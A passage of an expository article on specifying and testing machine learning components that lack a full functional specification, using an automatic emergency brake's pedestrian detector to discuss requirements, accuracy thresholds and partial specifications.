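# Specifying and testing machine learning components without full functional specifications

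## What a functional specification does, and why learned components lack one

A functional specification states which output is correct for every input a piece of software may receive. A payroll program has one, so anyone with the pay rules can work out what each employee should get and check the program's output. A machine learning component is part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers mostly use machine learning for tasks whose rules nobody has managed to write down, such as transcribing speech or spotting a person in a photograph, so these components tend to lack a functional specification. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) calls them "data-driven components" and makes the missing specification part of the definition.

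### Requirements on the world, specifications of the machine

The usual account of what a specification is goes back to the British software engineer Michael Jackson. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the world from the machine, by which he means the computer with its program. A requirement is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world: the lift should come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. A specification describes how the machine must behave at the boundary where it meets the world, and it may mention only events and states that both sides share, such as a sensor reading or a signal to a motor. Assumptions about the world, which hold whatever the machine does, connect the two. Jackson writes the relation as

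E, S ⊢ R

which means that an engineer can deduce the requirement R from the environment properties E and the specification S, with no further knowledge of the world.

His lift example shows how the deduction works. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the computer can't directly detect the car's position. It has a sensor that comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches short of the floor, and it can switch off the motor, after which the car travels another 8 inches. One rule is enough to stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is to switch off the motor when the sensor comes on. The programmer who wrote the rule didn't need to know anything about lifts. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, had earlier used a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo to set out the conditions such a rule must meet. It must refer only to shared events,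 constrain only events that the machine controls, and never depend on what happens later. "Nobody enters without paying" works as a requirement but not as a specification, because the turnstile's computer gets no signal when a visitor walks in.

Verification checks the implementation, which is the program itself, against the specification; validation checks whether the system serves its purpose in the world. A system can pass verification and fail validation. *Gathering Requirements*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025), describes how Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran the runway in Warsaw in 1993. To keep the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane after landing, from engaging in the air, the plane's software blocked them unless at least 6.3 tons rested on each landing gear or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Rain and strong wind kept both conditions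 false for several seconds after touchdown, so the software continued to block the reversers, as its specification required. Software engineers define a bug as a mismatch between implementation and specification, and by that definition the software had none. The specification relied on a wrong assumption about what the sensors would read once the plane was on the ground.

A failure occurs when a system does not do what it should. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, such as a wrong comparison sign that sits in a program for years until some input triggers it. Failures of learned models are easy enough to observe, but Jöckel and colleagues find nothing in a trained model that corresponds to a fault, a defect that an engineer could locate and repair on its own. Engineers instead build a new model when the current one is not good enough.

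### Why "pedestrian" has no input-output definition

In a car with an automatic emergency brake, a camera records the road ahead, a trained model classifies each image as containing a pedestrian or not, and a control program applies the brakes if that pedestrian is in the car's path. The requirement is that the car brakes in time when somebody is in the way and does not brake hard on an empty road. The assumptions include how quickly the brakes slow the car on a wet surface and how accurately the camera records the scene.

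Jackson holds that engineers should be able to refine a specification into statements such as "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", where c depends only on what has already crossed the boundary. For the emergency brake, e is the brake command and t follows from stopping distances, but nobody can write c. It would have to be a condition on the pixel values in the camera's images that is true when the images show a pedestrian in the car's path and false otherwise.

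Part of the difficulty is defining the word "pedestrian". A person in a wheelchair presumably counts, and so does a child on a scooter, but it is less clear whether a road worker half inside a manhole or somebody sitting on the kerb does. Jackson warns that everyday nouns often make poor terms for a requirement. Airline staff talk about flights all day, yet it is hard to say whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can become two when different planes fly its two legs. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) describe the same problem for the emergency brake. They note that pedestrians are young and old and that some carry bags or umbrellas, and they see no way to state unambiguously which types the system covers. In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) also uses the pedestrian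 as her example of a hard-to-specify concept. She proposes extracting a commonly accepted benchmark for such concepts, which engineers could use to look for gaps in a dataset.

Even if a committee settled what the word covers, it would still have no rule for getting from pixels to the answer. Berry makes this point in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* with stop signs, which are far more uniform than people. Anyone can ask for all the images that contain a stop sign, but there is no "actionable" specification, one that an engineer could apply to pick out exactly those images. People recognize stop signs effortlessly but cannot say how. According to Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, there is evidence that rules can only partly capture human categories like this one and that examples have to supply the rest, which is why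 engineers train a detector.

Ordinary software is often badly specified too. In *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems*, Kästner and Kang (2020) point out that software engineers routinely build on vague and unreliable components, and Kästner and Kang see few problems that are truly unique to machine learning. But two firms that disagree over a vague specification for a billing program can tighten the wording until it settles the dispute, whereas better wording for the pedestrian detector narrows the scope without ever arriving at c.

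### What engineers use a specification for

Testers derive tests from the functional specification. A test case, in the standard definition, consists of an input, the conditions of execution and the expected result, and the tester takes the expected result from the specification. For the lift, the expected result when the sensor is on is that the motor goes off. The pedestrian detector has no such specification, so somebody has to look at each image and decide what is in it. The tester also has no complete list of the kinds of image to try.

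A specification also divides the work. Jackson describes it as a bridge between people who understand the environment and people who write programs, so that each group can reason without needing to know what the other knows. In the car industry the two groups often work for different companies, and a carmaker that buys a detector from a supplier needs something in the contract that both sides can check.

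The same division lets investigators assign blame. Suppose the lift stops between floors. If the program left the motor running after the sensor came on, the programmers are at fault. If the car slid ten inches where the lift engineers had promised eight, the assumption was false and the lift engineers are at fault. If the program and the assumption were both correct, somebody made a mistake in the deduction. Now suppose the emergency brake fails to respond to a man in a dark coat who has knelt to tie his shoe. The supplier can argue that nobody promised detection of kneeling men in dark coats, and the carmaker can reply that he is obviously a pedestrian, but they have no document to settle the dispute.

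Safety engineers depend the most on functional specifications. They write a safety case, a documented argument that traces each hazard through the safety requirements and the design to the software, with test results and other evidence that the software meets those requirements. Salay and Czarnecki observe that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes a complete specification of the safety requirements. A specification is valuable in a safety case because it covers a whole class of inputs, possibly an infinite one, while a test result covers only one input.

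### Whether data can take the specification's place

Because the training data determines much of what a learned component does, several writers treat it as the specification. Banks and Ashmore, in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, assert that training data captures the requirements the trained algorithm should satisfy. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise describes the specification of a learned component as a set of training examples, but one that "will always be incomplete".

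Salay and Czarnecki reject using a training set in place of a specification, first because it is incomplete. It contains finitely many images, and the car will encounter others. To generalize to a new image, engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. The National Academies state this assumption explicitly and concede that it is hard to satisfy for some learning algorithms.

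The situations that matter most for safety, such as a child running out between parked cars at dusk, are often rare on the road and therefore in the data. Statistical learning tends to sacrifice performance on such cases for a low overall error rate. *Machine Learning in Production* describes an obstacle detector on a driverless train that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. The data also becomes outdated, as when a detector was trained on images collected before rental scooters spread through cities.

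Training cannot count as verification either. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a trained model fits its training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so a good fit is not independent evidence. Labelling mistakes are another reason not to treat the training set as the specification. Annotators sometimes overlook a person or draw the box in the wrong place. If the training set were the specification, those labels would be correct by definition. Engineers call them errors and fix them, so they are judging the data by some standard outside it.

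Kuwajima and two colleagues at the car-parts maker Denso want a development process that includes requirements and design. In common practice, they note, a team pools whatever data it has and splits it into training and test sets. The two sets then resemble each other, but nobody knows how either relates to real road conditions. They propose to treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developer and customer would first agree on the conditions that the test data must reflect and the performance they need in each condition. Engineers would then design a training set to reach that performance, since they cannot design the millions of parameters that training produces. In the paper's illustration, 40 percent of the test data comes from fine days, 30 percent from fine nights, 20 percent from rainy days and 10 percent from rainy nights.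 The model must recognise 90 percent of pedestrians on a fine day and 85 percent on a fine night.

This deals with some of the objections. Engineers can compare a written distribution with new data from the road and notice when conditions have drifted from it. They can ask for better performance in the conditions where mistakes do the most harm, and the supplier and the carmaker can sign an agreement on the target. But a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still reach 85 percent on fine nights, unless wheelchair users are made a separate category. The people who label the test images also still have to decide, image by image, who counts as a pedestrian. Test data of this sort fixes how often the component must be right under stated conditions, but not which output is right for the next image, and on that point Salay and Czarnecki have the stronger argument. Kuwajima et al. are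 right that a project needs an agreed target before training starts, and that a random split of leftover data is a poor one.

Kuwajima and colleagues also tried to measure how the missing specification affects ordinary quality control. SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 series, is an international standard for the quality of systems and software. They checked its 366 quality measure elements, the raw counts from which an assessor computes quality scores, against four characteristics of learned models: lack of requirements specification, lack of design specification, lack of robustness and lack of transparency. They marked 20 of the 1,464 combinations as affected, eight of them because of the missing requirements specification. The 20 are under 1.5 percent of the total and include none of the 29 elements for performance efficiency or the 22 for security, but functional correctness is affected. The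 standard scores it as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B the number of functions considered. For the emergency brake an assessor can fill in neither, since pedestrian detection might be one function or a great many. The tally dates from 2019, rests on their own judgement and gives every element the same weight, so it is a better guide to where the gap lies than to how large it is.

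Without a functional specification, testers can still count failures and use them to estimate reliability. A demand is an occasion for the system to act, such as one braking situation for the emergency brake. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from its operational profile, the distribution of demands it will meet in use. The lower this probability, the more reliable the system. Jöckel and colleagues therefore want correctness requirements for learned components to be probabilistic, for example that the component detects stop signs correctly with a probability of 91 percent. They suggest that a test should also carry a confidence level, such as 99.9 percent confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95 percent. *Machine Learning in Production* warns against this way of thinking because a trained model usually makes the same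 mistake every time it gets the same input, and its mistakes cluster in particular groups of people, so they are not random in the way that the breaking of a steel axle is. The warning is sound, but the probability is still meaningful because the next demand is random. A detector that misses every wheelchair user and nobody else has a definite failure rate, which depends on how often wheelchair users cross in front of the car. If the car moves to a street outside a hospital, where they cross more often, the rate rises even though the software is unchanged.

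## Dividing requirements into service requirements and competency requirements

A carmaker buying a pedestrian detector can require it to answer within a tenth of a second, use a fixed output format and fit into the available memory. These are service requirements, which concern how the component serves the system around it, and the carmaker can state them without defining "pedestrian". The carmaker also wants the detector to find pedestrians, including at night. This is a competency requirement, which concerns how well the component performs a task whose correct input-output behaviour nobody has fully specified.

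A requirement is a service requirement if a checker can decide conformance without knowing the right answer to the task, and a competency requirement if they can't. An engineer can confirm that the detector took 80 milliseconds without knowing what the image showed. Checking that it found 99 percent of pedestrians requires knowing where the pedestrians were.

Salay and Czarnecki make a similar distinction, but they use it to decide where to use machine learning at all. They propose adding a decision gate to ISO 26262, at which a team asks whether a safety requirement can be completely specified. If it can, the team must implement it with conventional programming. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" cannot be completely specified because of the word "pedestrian". If a component has both kinds of safety requirement, they suggest considering a split into a programmed part and a learned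 part. The division into service and competency requirements also applies within a learned component that cannot be split, since a trained network still has to produce its output on time.

### Ten requirements on a pedestrian detector

The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Requirement | Kind | Who can state it | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return a result within 100 milliseconds of receiving an image | Service | Brake engineers, from stopping distances | Time it on the car's own computer under full load |
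| Process 20 images a second without dropping any | Service | Brake and camera engineers | Count images in and results out over a long run |
| Give a box, a score from 0 to 1 and a time stamp for each detection | Service | Programmers of the brake controller | Run a format check on every output |
| Use at most 2 gigabytes of memory | Service | Hardware engineers | Measure peak use |
| Report a fault within 200 milliseconds if the camera signal stops or freezes | Service | Safety engineers | Cut or freeze the signal and time the report |
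| Detect in time at least 98.5 percent of pedestrians who enter the car's path | Competency | Safety engineers, from a target for the whole car | Run labelled braking situations drawn from the operational profile |
| Detect at least 99 percent of pedestrians 10 to 30 metres ahead | Competency | Brake engineers for the distances, safety engineers for the rate | Compare outputs with labelled images at measured distances |
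| Detect at least 95 percent of pedestrians 30 to 60 metres ahead | Competency | The same | The same |
| Detect in time at least 97 percent of pedestrians who enter the path at night | Competency | Safety engineers | Run labelled night situations |
| Cause at most one needless hard braking in 100,000 kilometres | Competency | The carmaker, weighing rear-end collisions and annoyed drivers | Replay recorded drives and have people judge each brake command |

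A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image could meet all five service requirements, and an accurate detector can still be useless if it is too slow. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) describes data scientists who deliver a model that is accurate enough but too slow for production, because nobody told them how fast it had to be. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in a second, so if the detector takes half a second too long, the car travels about another 7 metres.

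The requirement on camera failure is a service requirement only because a checker can recognize a dead or frozen signal without interpreting what is in the picture. If the carmaker instead required a warning whenever fog is too thick for the detector to find a pedestrian, a checker would have to know whether a pedestrian was there, so it would be a competency requirement.

### How to state a competency requirement

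Without a functional specification, a competency requirement needs a task, operating conditions, a measure, a threshold and a confidence level. For the emergency brake, the requirement might be that the detector shall find pedestrians who enter the car's path (the task) on urban roads in daylight (the conditions). The proportion of such situations in which it finds the person in time (the measure) shall be at least 98.5 percent (the threshold), and the tests shall support that figure with 95 percent confidence. The confidence level largely determines how many situations the supplier has to test.

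*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a smaller example of a system that must tell dogs from cats in pictures from Germany with 90 percent reliability. The requirement comes with a statistical model of what dogs and cats in Germany look like, from which a tester can draw test cases. The example doesn't specify a confidence level, so a supplier could claim to have met the requirement after testing the system on ten pictures and getting nine right.

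A useless component can score very well on a poorly chosen measure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) mentions a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always reports "no melanoma" would be about as accurate. For rare events, engineers usually prefer recall (the share of real cases that the component finds) and precision (the share of its alarms that are real).

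Berry shows why even these numbers mean little without knowing the conditions of use. In his example, 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. A model returns 400 images, of which 190 contain one, so its recall is 190/200, or 95 percent, and its precision is 190/400, or 47.5 percent. If people want the images to train another model, the low precision is tolerable because they can remove the 210 wrong images by hand, looking through 400 images instead of 1,000. A self-driving car using the same model would keep stopping for signs that are not there, and surprised drivers would hit it from behind.

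### Deriving the threshold from a target for the whole car

Suppose the carmaker will accept at most one failed emergency braking in 5 million kilometres. Suppose also that a pedestrian enters the path of one of its cars, and the driver doesn't react, once in every 100,000 kilometres. In 5 million kilometres the system then faces 50 demands and may fail on one of them, which gives a permitted probability of failure on demand of 1/50, or 0.02. The camera, the control program and the brakes will use up some of this. If together they fail on 0.5 percent of demands, the detector may fail on

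0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015

of them, so it must detect at least 98.5 percent of these pedestrians in time. The subtraction errs on the side of caution, because the chance that at least one part fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If pedestrians step out twice as often as the carmaker assumed, the permitted probability falls to 0.01, the detector's share falls to 0.005 and the threshold rises to 99.5 percent. A mistake about the road can therefore alter the threshold as much as a change of safety policy.

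The calculation gives a rate per braking situation, whereas developers usually report a rate per image. At 20 images a second, a detector that misses people in one image in five could still detect nearly everyone in time if the misses were scattered. With the same miss rate, it could also miss a kneeling man in every image. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires data on how the misses cluster.

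Engineers in the car industry reason this way. One engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the goal of not hitting an object more than once in a billion hours, then divides that goal among the parts of the system. Another described running several algorithms and sensors in parallel, so that they are unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian and the requirement on each stays reasonable.

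The carmaker can't calculate how many failures are acceptable. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that no uniform number could work, because the threshold reflects how much harm people will tolerate, which depends on the use. A melanoma detector that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check-up should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with a lower score. The researchers expect the European standard on accuracy, still a draft in early 2026, to prescribe procedures and let providers set the levels. In most cases, providers may also assess their own conformity.

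Berry suggests requiring the component to match or beat the average recall and precision of the experts who label the test images. He guesses that people recognize stop signs with about 99 percent recall and precision, and says that somebody should test this. A human benchmark is easy to defend in public, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that somebody still has to choose between the average human and the best one.

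### What practitioners say about setting such requirements

In the interview studies, people find service requirements manageable but thresholds hard to set. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies that work on perception for driver assistance and automated driving. One interviewee wondered whether recognizing 99 percent of objects was good enough, and whether perfect recall would make up for 50 percent precision. Another said the conventional approach still works for the parts of the vehicle outside the automated driving software. For that software, his team had overall metrics for safety and comfort but no precise specification for every function. Several teams start with a rough set of requirements and refine it as they see how the vehicle behaves in tests. The interviewees could not disclose their actual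 target levels because of confidentiality.

Clear requirements can also be impossible to meet. Two of the 19 described clients who set well-written accuracy targets and then sent data that made those targets impossible to reach. A supplier can often tell before training that a model will not fit into 2 gigabytes of memory, but it usually has to try before it knows whether 98.5 percent accuracy is achievable.

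For an earlier and much smaller study, *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists. One insisted that a project needs a specified evaluation metric to succeed, but said that customers don't understand the metrics. He liked to use lift, the factor by which a model beats random choice. If women between 20 and 40 make up 15 percent of a population and 60 percent of the people a model picks out, the lift is 60/15, or 4. Customers can grasp "four times better than chance" more easily than a precision of 60 percent, which sounds poor if they don't know how rare the group is.

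These complaints are common. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 interview and survey studies, which had more than 4,758 participants in total. Seventeen of the 50 reported unrealistic expectations, such as customers who demand no false positives. Seventeen reported trouble translating business goals into performance metrics, and 19 reported that the lack of specifications makes models hard to test, with accuracy thresholds a particular difficulty. The counts are of papers, many of which were about something else, so they don't measure what share of practitioners has the problem. The newest papers date from 2022.

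### Functional requirements, non-functional requirements and the MLTE quality model

Software engineers have long divided requirements into functional ones, which state what a system does, and non-functional ones, which state qualities such as speed or security. They disagree about whether the accuracy of a learned component is a functional or a non-functional requirement. Vogelsang and Borg agree with one of the data scientists they interviewed, who called predictive power a functional requirement. *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (Habibullah and Horkoff, 2021) lists performance, transparency and fairness as non-functional requirements. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) also classes performance objectives as non-functional.

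Both views are partly right. Finding pedestrians is what the detector does, but "98.5 percent of the time" describes how well it does it. The right-answer test avoids this dispute and divides the requirements differently. The output format is a functional matter and latency a non-functional one, but a checker can verify both without labelled images. Checking the detection rate requires labels under either heading. For planning the work, knowing which requirements need labels is more useful than knowing which are functional, because labels cost money and people disagree about them.

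A recent attempt to organize requirements on learned components divides them by where engineers can test them. Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE) is an open-source tool for agreeing on requirements and recording evidence that a model meets them. In Maffey and colleagues' design, developers and customers first negotiate an accuracy goal and improve the model until it meets that goal. They then negotiate requirements for robustness, fairness and running costs. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) has since added a list of 30 quality attributes in seven categories to the tool.

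Lewis and colleagues criticize ISO 25059, the existing standard for the quality of AI systems, for mixing attributes of the component with attributes of the whole system. One system attribute is co-existence, the ability to share a computer without harming other programs. The developer of a pedestrian detector can't test co-existence on the detector alone, although it may lead to a limit on the detector's memory. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, merged the duplicates into 80 groups, and classified each group as applying to the component, the system or both. They found 44 that engineers could test on the component, and reduced these to 30 by further merging and sorting. The sorters' agreement was only moderate at first, with a kappa of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they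 settled their differences by discussion.

The seven categories do not separate service requirements from competency requirements. "Continued operation", for instance, includes response time and resource use, which need no labelled data, but also robustness, which needs it because the model defines robustness as maintaining functional correctness under stated conditions. A team can use the list to avoid forgetting a requirement, but would still have to work out which items need labelled data.

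To validate the model, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 invited practitioners in August and September 2025. All 22 agreed, 15 of them strongly, that considering quality attributes in testing exposes more problems before production. Few people in the field would reject that statement, and it concerns quality attributes in general more than these 30. The survey did not compare teams that used the list with teams that didn't, and a user study is still to come.

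The survey also asked which properties participants "do (or should)" usually test. Predictive quality, which includes accuracy, was the most common answer, with about 19 percent of the 128 answers, compared with about 6 percent each for latency, bias and inference quality. The researchers see this as confirmation that testing concentrates on prediction, but the evidence is weaker than that because four-fifths of the answers named something else and the question combined what people test with what they think they should test.

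Participants rated resource use and response time among the five easiest attributes to test, as one would expect of service requirements. They rated resistance to malicious use, resilience, societal and ethical risk, interpretability, and explainability as the hardest. Functional correctness was not among the hardest, so needing to know the right answer is evidently only one of the things that make a requirement hard to check.

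### Robustness, fairness and calibrated confidence

Some familiar requirements are actually several requirements under one name. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, note that robustness still has no formal definition and that people use the word for different properties. If it means that the detector must find 97 percent of pedestrians in rain, it is an ordinary competency requirement with rain as the operating condition. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which documents an open-source pedestrian emergency brake built for a simulator, divides the safety requirements on the brake's learned component into performance and robustness requirements. If robustness has the same meaning as in the rain example, both kinds are competency requirements.

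Robustness can also mean that the detector's answer must not change when the image becomes slightly darker. This is a competency requirement, because writing it requires knowing that a slightly darker pedestrian is still a pedestrian. It resembles a service requirement in that a checker can verify it by comparing two outputs, even if neither output is known to be correct. It is a partial specification of the if-then kind, and the detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would satisfy it.

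How a fairness requirement can be tested depends even more on how fairness is defined. Testing whether the detector finds children as reliably as adults requires labels showing who is a pedestrian and who is a child. Combinations of characteristics soon require very large test sets. A bank that must approve the same share of loans in two groups can count approvals without knowing which applicants would have repaid. A rule against using a protected characteristic, such as gender, can be checked from a list of the inputs, though other inputs can carry the same information. This rule does not help with a pedestrian detector, because it receives pixels, with no separate gender input to remove. Practitioners do not always separate fairness from accuracy. One respondent in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) held that a model with accuracy above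 80 percent is fair.

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each answer, and the brake controller may use it to decide whether to brake. Requiring the score to lie between 0 and 1 is a service requirement. Requiring it to be calibrated, so that about 90 percent of the detections with a score of 0.9 really are pedestrians, is a competency requirement. It is an unusual one because no single output can violate it. Calibration also isn't enough by itself. If 2 percent of images contain a pedestrian, a program that gives every image a 0.02 chance of containing one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish images with pedestrians from images without them. A calibration requirement therefore has to accompany a detection requirement and can't replace it.

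### Whether a threshold is already a specification

Berry would say that the detector does have a specification. He argues that the measures, the acceptable values and the context information together are the requirements specification of such a component. In Jackson's scheme, he treats them as the specification S and "do it as well as a human would" as the requirement R. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) uses "specification" in much the same way for systems built on large language models, where teams treat reference datasets, scoring rubrics and thresholds as an executable specification that they run throughout the system's life.

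This is right in the sense that matters for a contract, because a supplier can meet or fail to meet a threshold stated with its conditions and confidence level. Berry expects the verdict to need judgement, for example when one measure just misses its threshold and all the others pass. But a threshold doesn't specify which output is right for a given image. A 99 percent threshold accepts two detectors that are each wrong in 1 percent of situations, even though they may disagree with each other in up to 2 percent of them.

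It also fits awkwardly into Jackson's scheme, because recall refers to pedestrians on the road and not only to what crosses the boundary between world and machine. The carmaker and the supplier could avoid this problem by defining the requirement as a score on a frozen set of labelled images, but a program could then pass by memorizing those images.

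## Writing partial specifications of competence

Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians, but engineers can write partial specifications, which define correct behaviour for some inputs, or some properties of that behaviour, and leave the rest open. For example, the detector must report a person standing in the lane five metres ahead in clear daylight, and must still report that person when the scene is slightly darker. Testers can use such a rule to decide which output is right for a given image, which they cannot do with a threshold.

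### If-then requirements over recognisable features

The Virginia driving code forbids following another vehicle too closely. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a requirement on a learned driving component: if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the component shall not accelerate. Ten metres is closer than the law ever allows, and the requirement only rules out accelerating, so a component that breaks the requirement also breaks the law. But a component can meet the requirement and still break the law, for example by keeping a steady speed eight metres behind a lorry.

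A program can check the "then" part with one comparison, acceleration ≤ 0. The "if" part is harder, because nobody can define "in the same lane" in pixels when lane markings may be solid, dashed or worn away. RBT4DNN instead learns from labelled images what the phrases look like. Engineers first write the requirement using terms from a fixed glossary, such as "within 10 metres". Software then labels each training image with the terms that apply to it. For driving scenes, it uses a scene graph, which records the objects in an image and their spatial relations. For photographs of faces and animals, it uses a visual question-answering model's answers to yes-or-no questions.

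A filter then selects the training images that satisfy the "if" part, and the engineers use them to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text. Without fine-tuning, Flux produced road scenes with cars going the wrong way and the camera at the wrong height. The fine-tuned model receives the "if" part as its prompt and generates new images. The component under test processes these images, and a program checks each output against the "then" part.

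Mozumder and colleagues tried this with 23 requirements: six on handwritten digits, six on photographs of celebrities, seven on scenes from a driving simulator and four on photographs of animals. The components were ordinary, fairly accurate models, such as a digit classifier that scored 99.49 percent on its usual test set. For the first 19 requirements, automatic classifiers judged that 91.9 percent of the generated images matched the "if" part. Ten runs, each with 1,000 images per requirement, exposed failures on 17 of the 19. On the animal requirements, three image classifiers passed between 93.7 and 99.5 percent of the tests. One requirement was that an animal with an exoskeleton, antennae and six legs must be labelled as some insect. In a typical failure, all three models labelled an image of a moth on a daisy "daisy".

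Some failures came from the requirement or the image generator. Under one requirement, the component had to slow down whenever a red or yellow light controlled its lane. It often didn't, but in the failing images the red light was so far down the road that good drivers wouldn't have slowed down either. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to the requirement, such as 25 metres.

Another requirement was to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. The researchers inspected 30 images from failed tests and found a vehicle within 10 metres in every one, so the component was right not to accelerate. They removed training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and fine-tuned the generator again. After that, one test in 1,000 failed, and that image was faulty too. The false positive rates they report, all below 11.5 percent, are shares of all tests, including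 those that passed. The rate for the green light requirement was 11.3 percent, and judging by the sample, every failure was a false alarm.

For the emergency brake, an engineer could write that if a pedestrian is within 10 metres, in front and in the car's lane, the detector shall report one. This condition contains the troublesome word "pedestrian", and whoever labels the training images has to decide what it covers. Much simpler terms cause trouble too. Mozumder and colleagues looked at ten photographs that annotators had labelled as showing a person with glasses and wavy hair but the classifiers had rejected. One person had no glasses and four didn't have wavy hair.

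Scenes that match no "if" part stay uncovered, as does anything that depends on a feature missing from the glossary. The generator also imitates the training images, so if they contain no wheelchair users, the tests will probably contain few or none. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) describes a way to control such a generator without a curated dataset or large-scale retraining. That could reduce the effort needed to test each requirement, but engineers would still have to think of the requirement.

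Rules about outputs alone apply to every input. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes 243 logical rules for labelling road videos, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six models trained on the videos broke at least one rule in at least 89 percent of their predictions, at every confidence threshold tested. In a medical example, a patient's predicted risk of diabetes should never be lower over ten years than over five. Neural networks broke this rule at some point for more than 99 percent of patients, and logistic regression did so for about 20 percent. Such rules catch absurd outputs but miss plausible mistakes. For example, a model that labels every red light green doesn't break the traffic light rule, because it never reports both colours together.

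### Requirements based on what people can still see

If frost on a lens doesn't stop a person from recognising a car, it shouldn't stop a vision component either. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this idea into requirements that a program can check. They first needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. A setting such as "brightness plus 30" won't do, because it helps a dark image and ruins a bright one. They used an existing measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives in the altered image, and defined the visual change as

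Δ = 1 − VIF

with Δ set to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. A value of 1 means that no visual information is left.

Next, the researchers measured how much change people tolerate. About 2,000 people, recruited online, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and chose "car" or "not car". For each of eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness, the researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered image. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. On the main dataset this produced 80,000 answers. The researchers sorted the answers by Δ and looked for the value at which accuracy fell significantly below people's accuracy on the originals. That value was 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for colour jitter, a random shift in colours.

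Two requirements use the limit. The first, correctness-preservation, is that the component must be at least as accurate on images altered up to the limit as on the originals. The second, prediction-preservation, is that the component must keep its answers as often under the full tolerated range of change as it does under barely visible change. Prediction-preservation is a metamorphic relation (a rule that links the outputs for related inputs). It compares the component's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels on the test images.

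Hu and colleagues checked 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some missed by a wide margin, including one model whose accuracy on small, low-resolution images dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 percent when the contrast changed. Others came so close that their failure is weak evidence of a problem. The measured accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, went from 99.53 to 99.08 percent under noise, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. ResNet50 may not have got worse at all, but it failed because the test couldn't rule out a drop.

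*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the same group, covering the whole range from the untouched image to complete distortion. The experiment used 14 kinds of alteration, and 7,718 people classified the images into 16 categories. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range, though three vision transformers came closest. People did about equally well under Gaussian noise and uniform noise, which look alike, but under heavy noise the models did better with the uniform kind. Human data for one kind of noise can therefore be reused for a similar-looking kind, but the models need testing on each. The models in both experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

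A weak component can satisfy these requirements. In a worked example by Hu and colleagues, a model that gets only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones right satisfies correctness-preservation. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would satisfy prediction-preservation as well, so the carmaker still needs to specify a detection rate. The limits also apply only to a particular kind of image. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the low-resolution set, so a carmaker that switches to a much poorer camera would have to repeat the human experiment. Because people had only a fifth of a second to look at each image, a driver who looks for longer could probably tolerate more frost than the limit allows.

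The requirements cover only altered versions of images that the tester already has. VIF works for noise, blur and colour but not for geometric changes such as rotation. Adding frost to an image also doesn't change a person's pose, so if the tester only has pictures of men standing, the requirements don't cover a man kneeling to tie his shoe.

### Capabilities and behavioural tests

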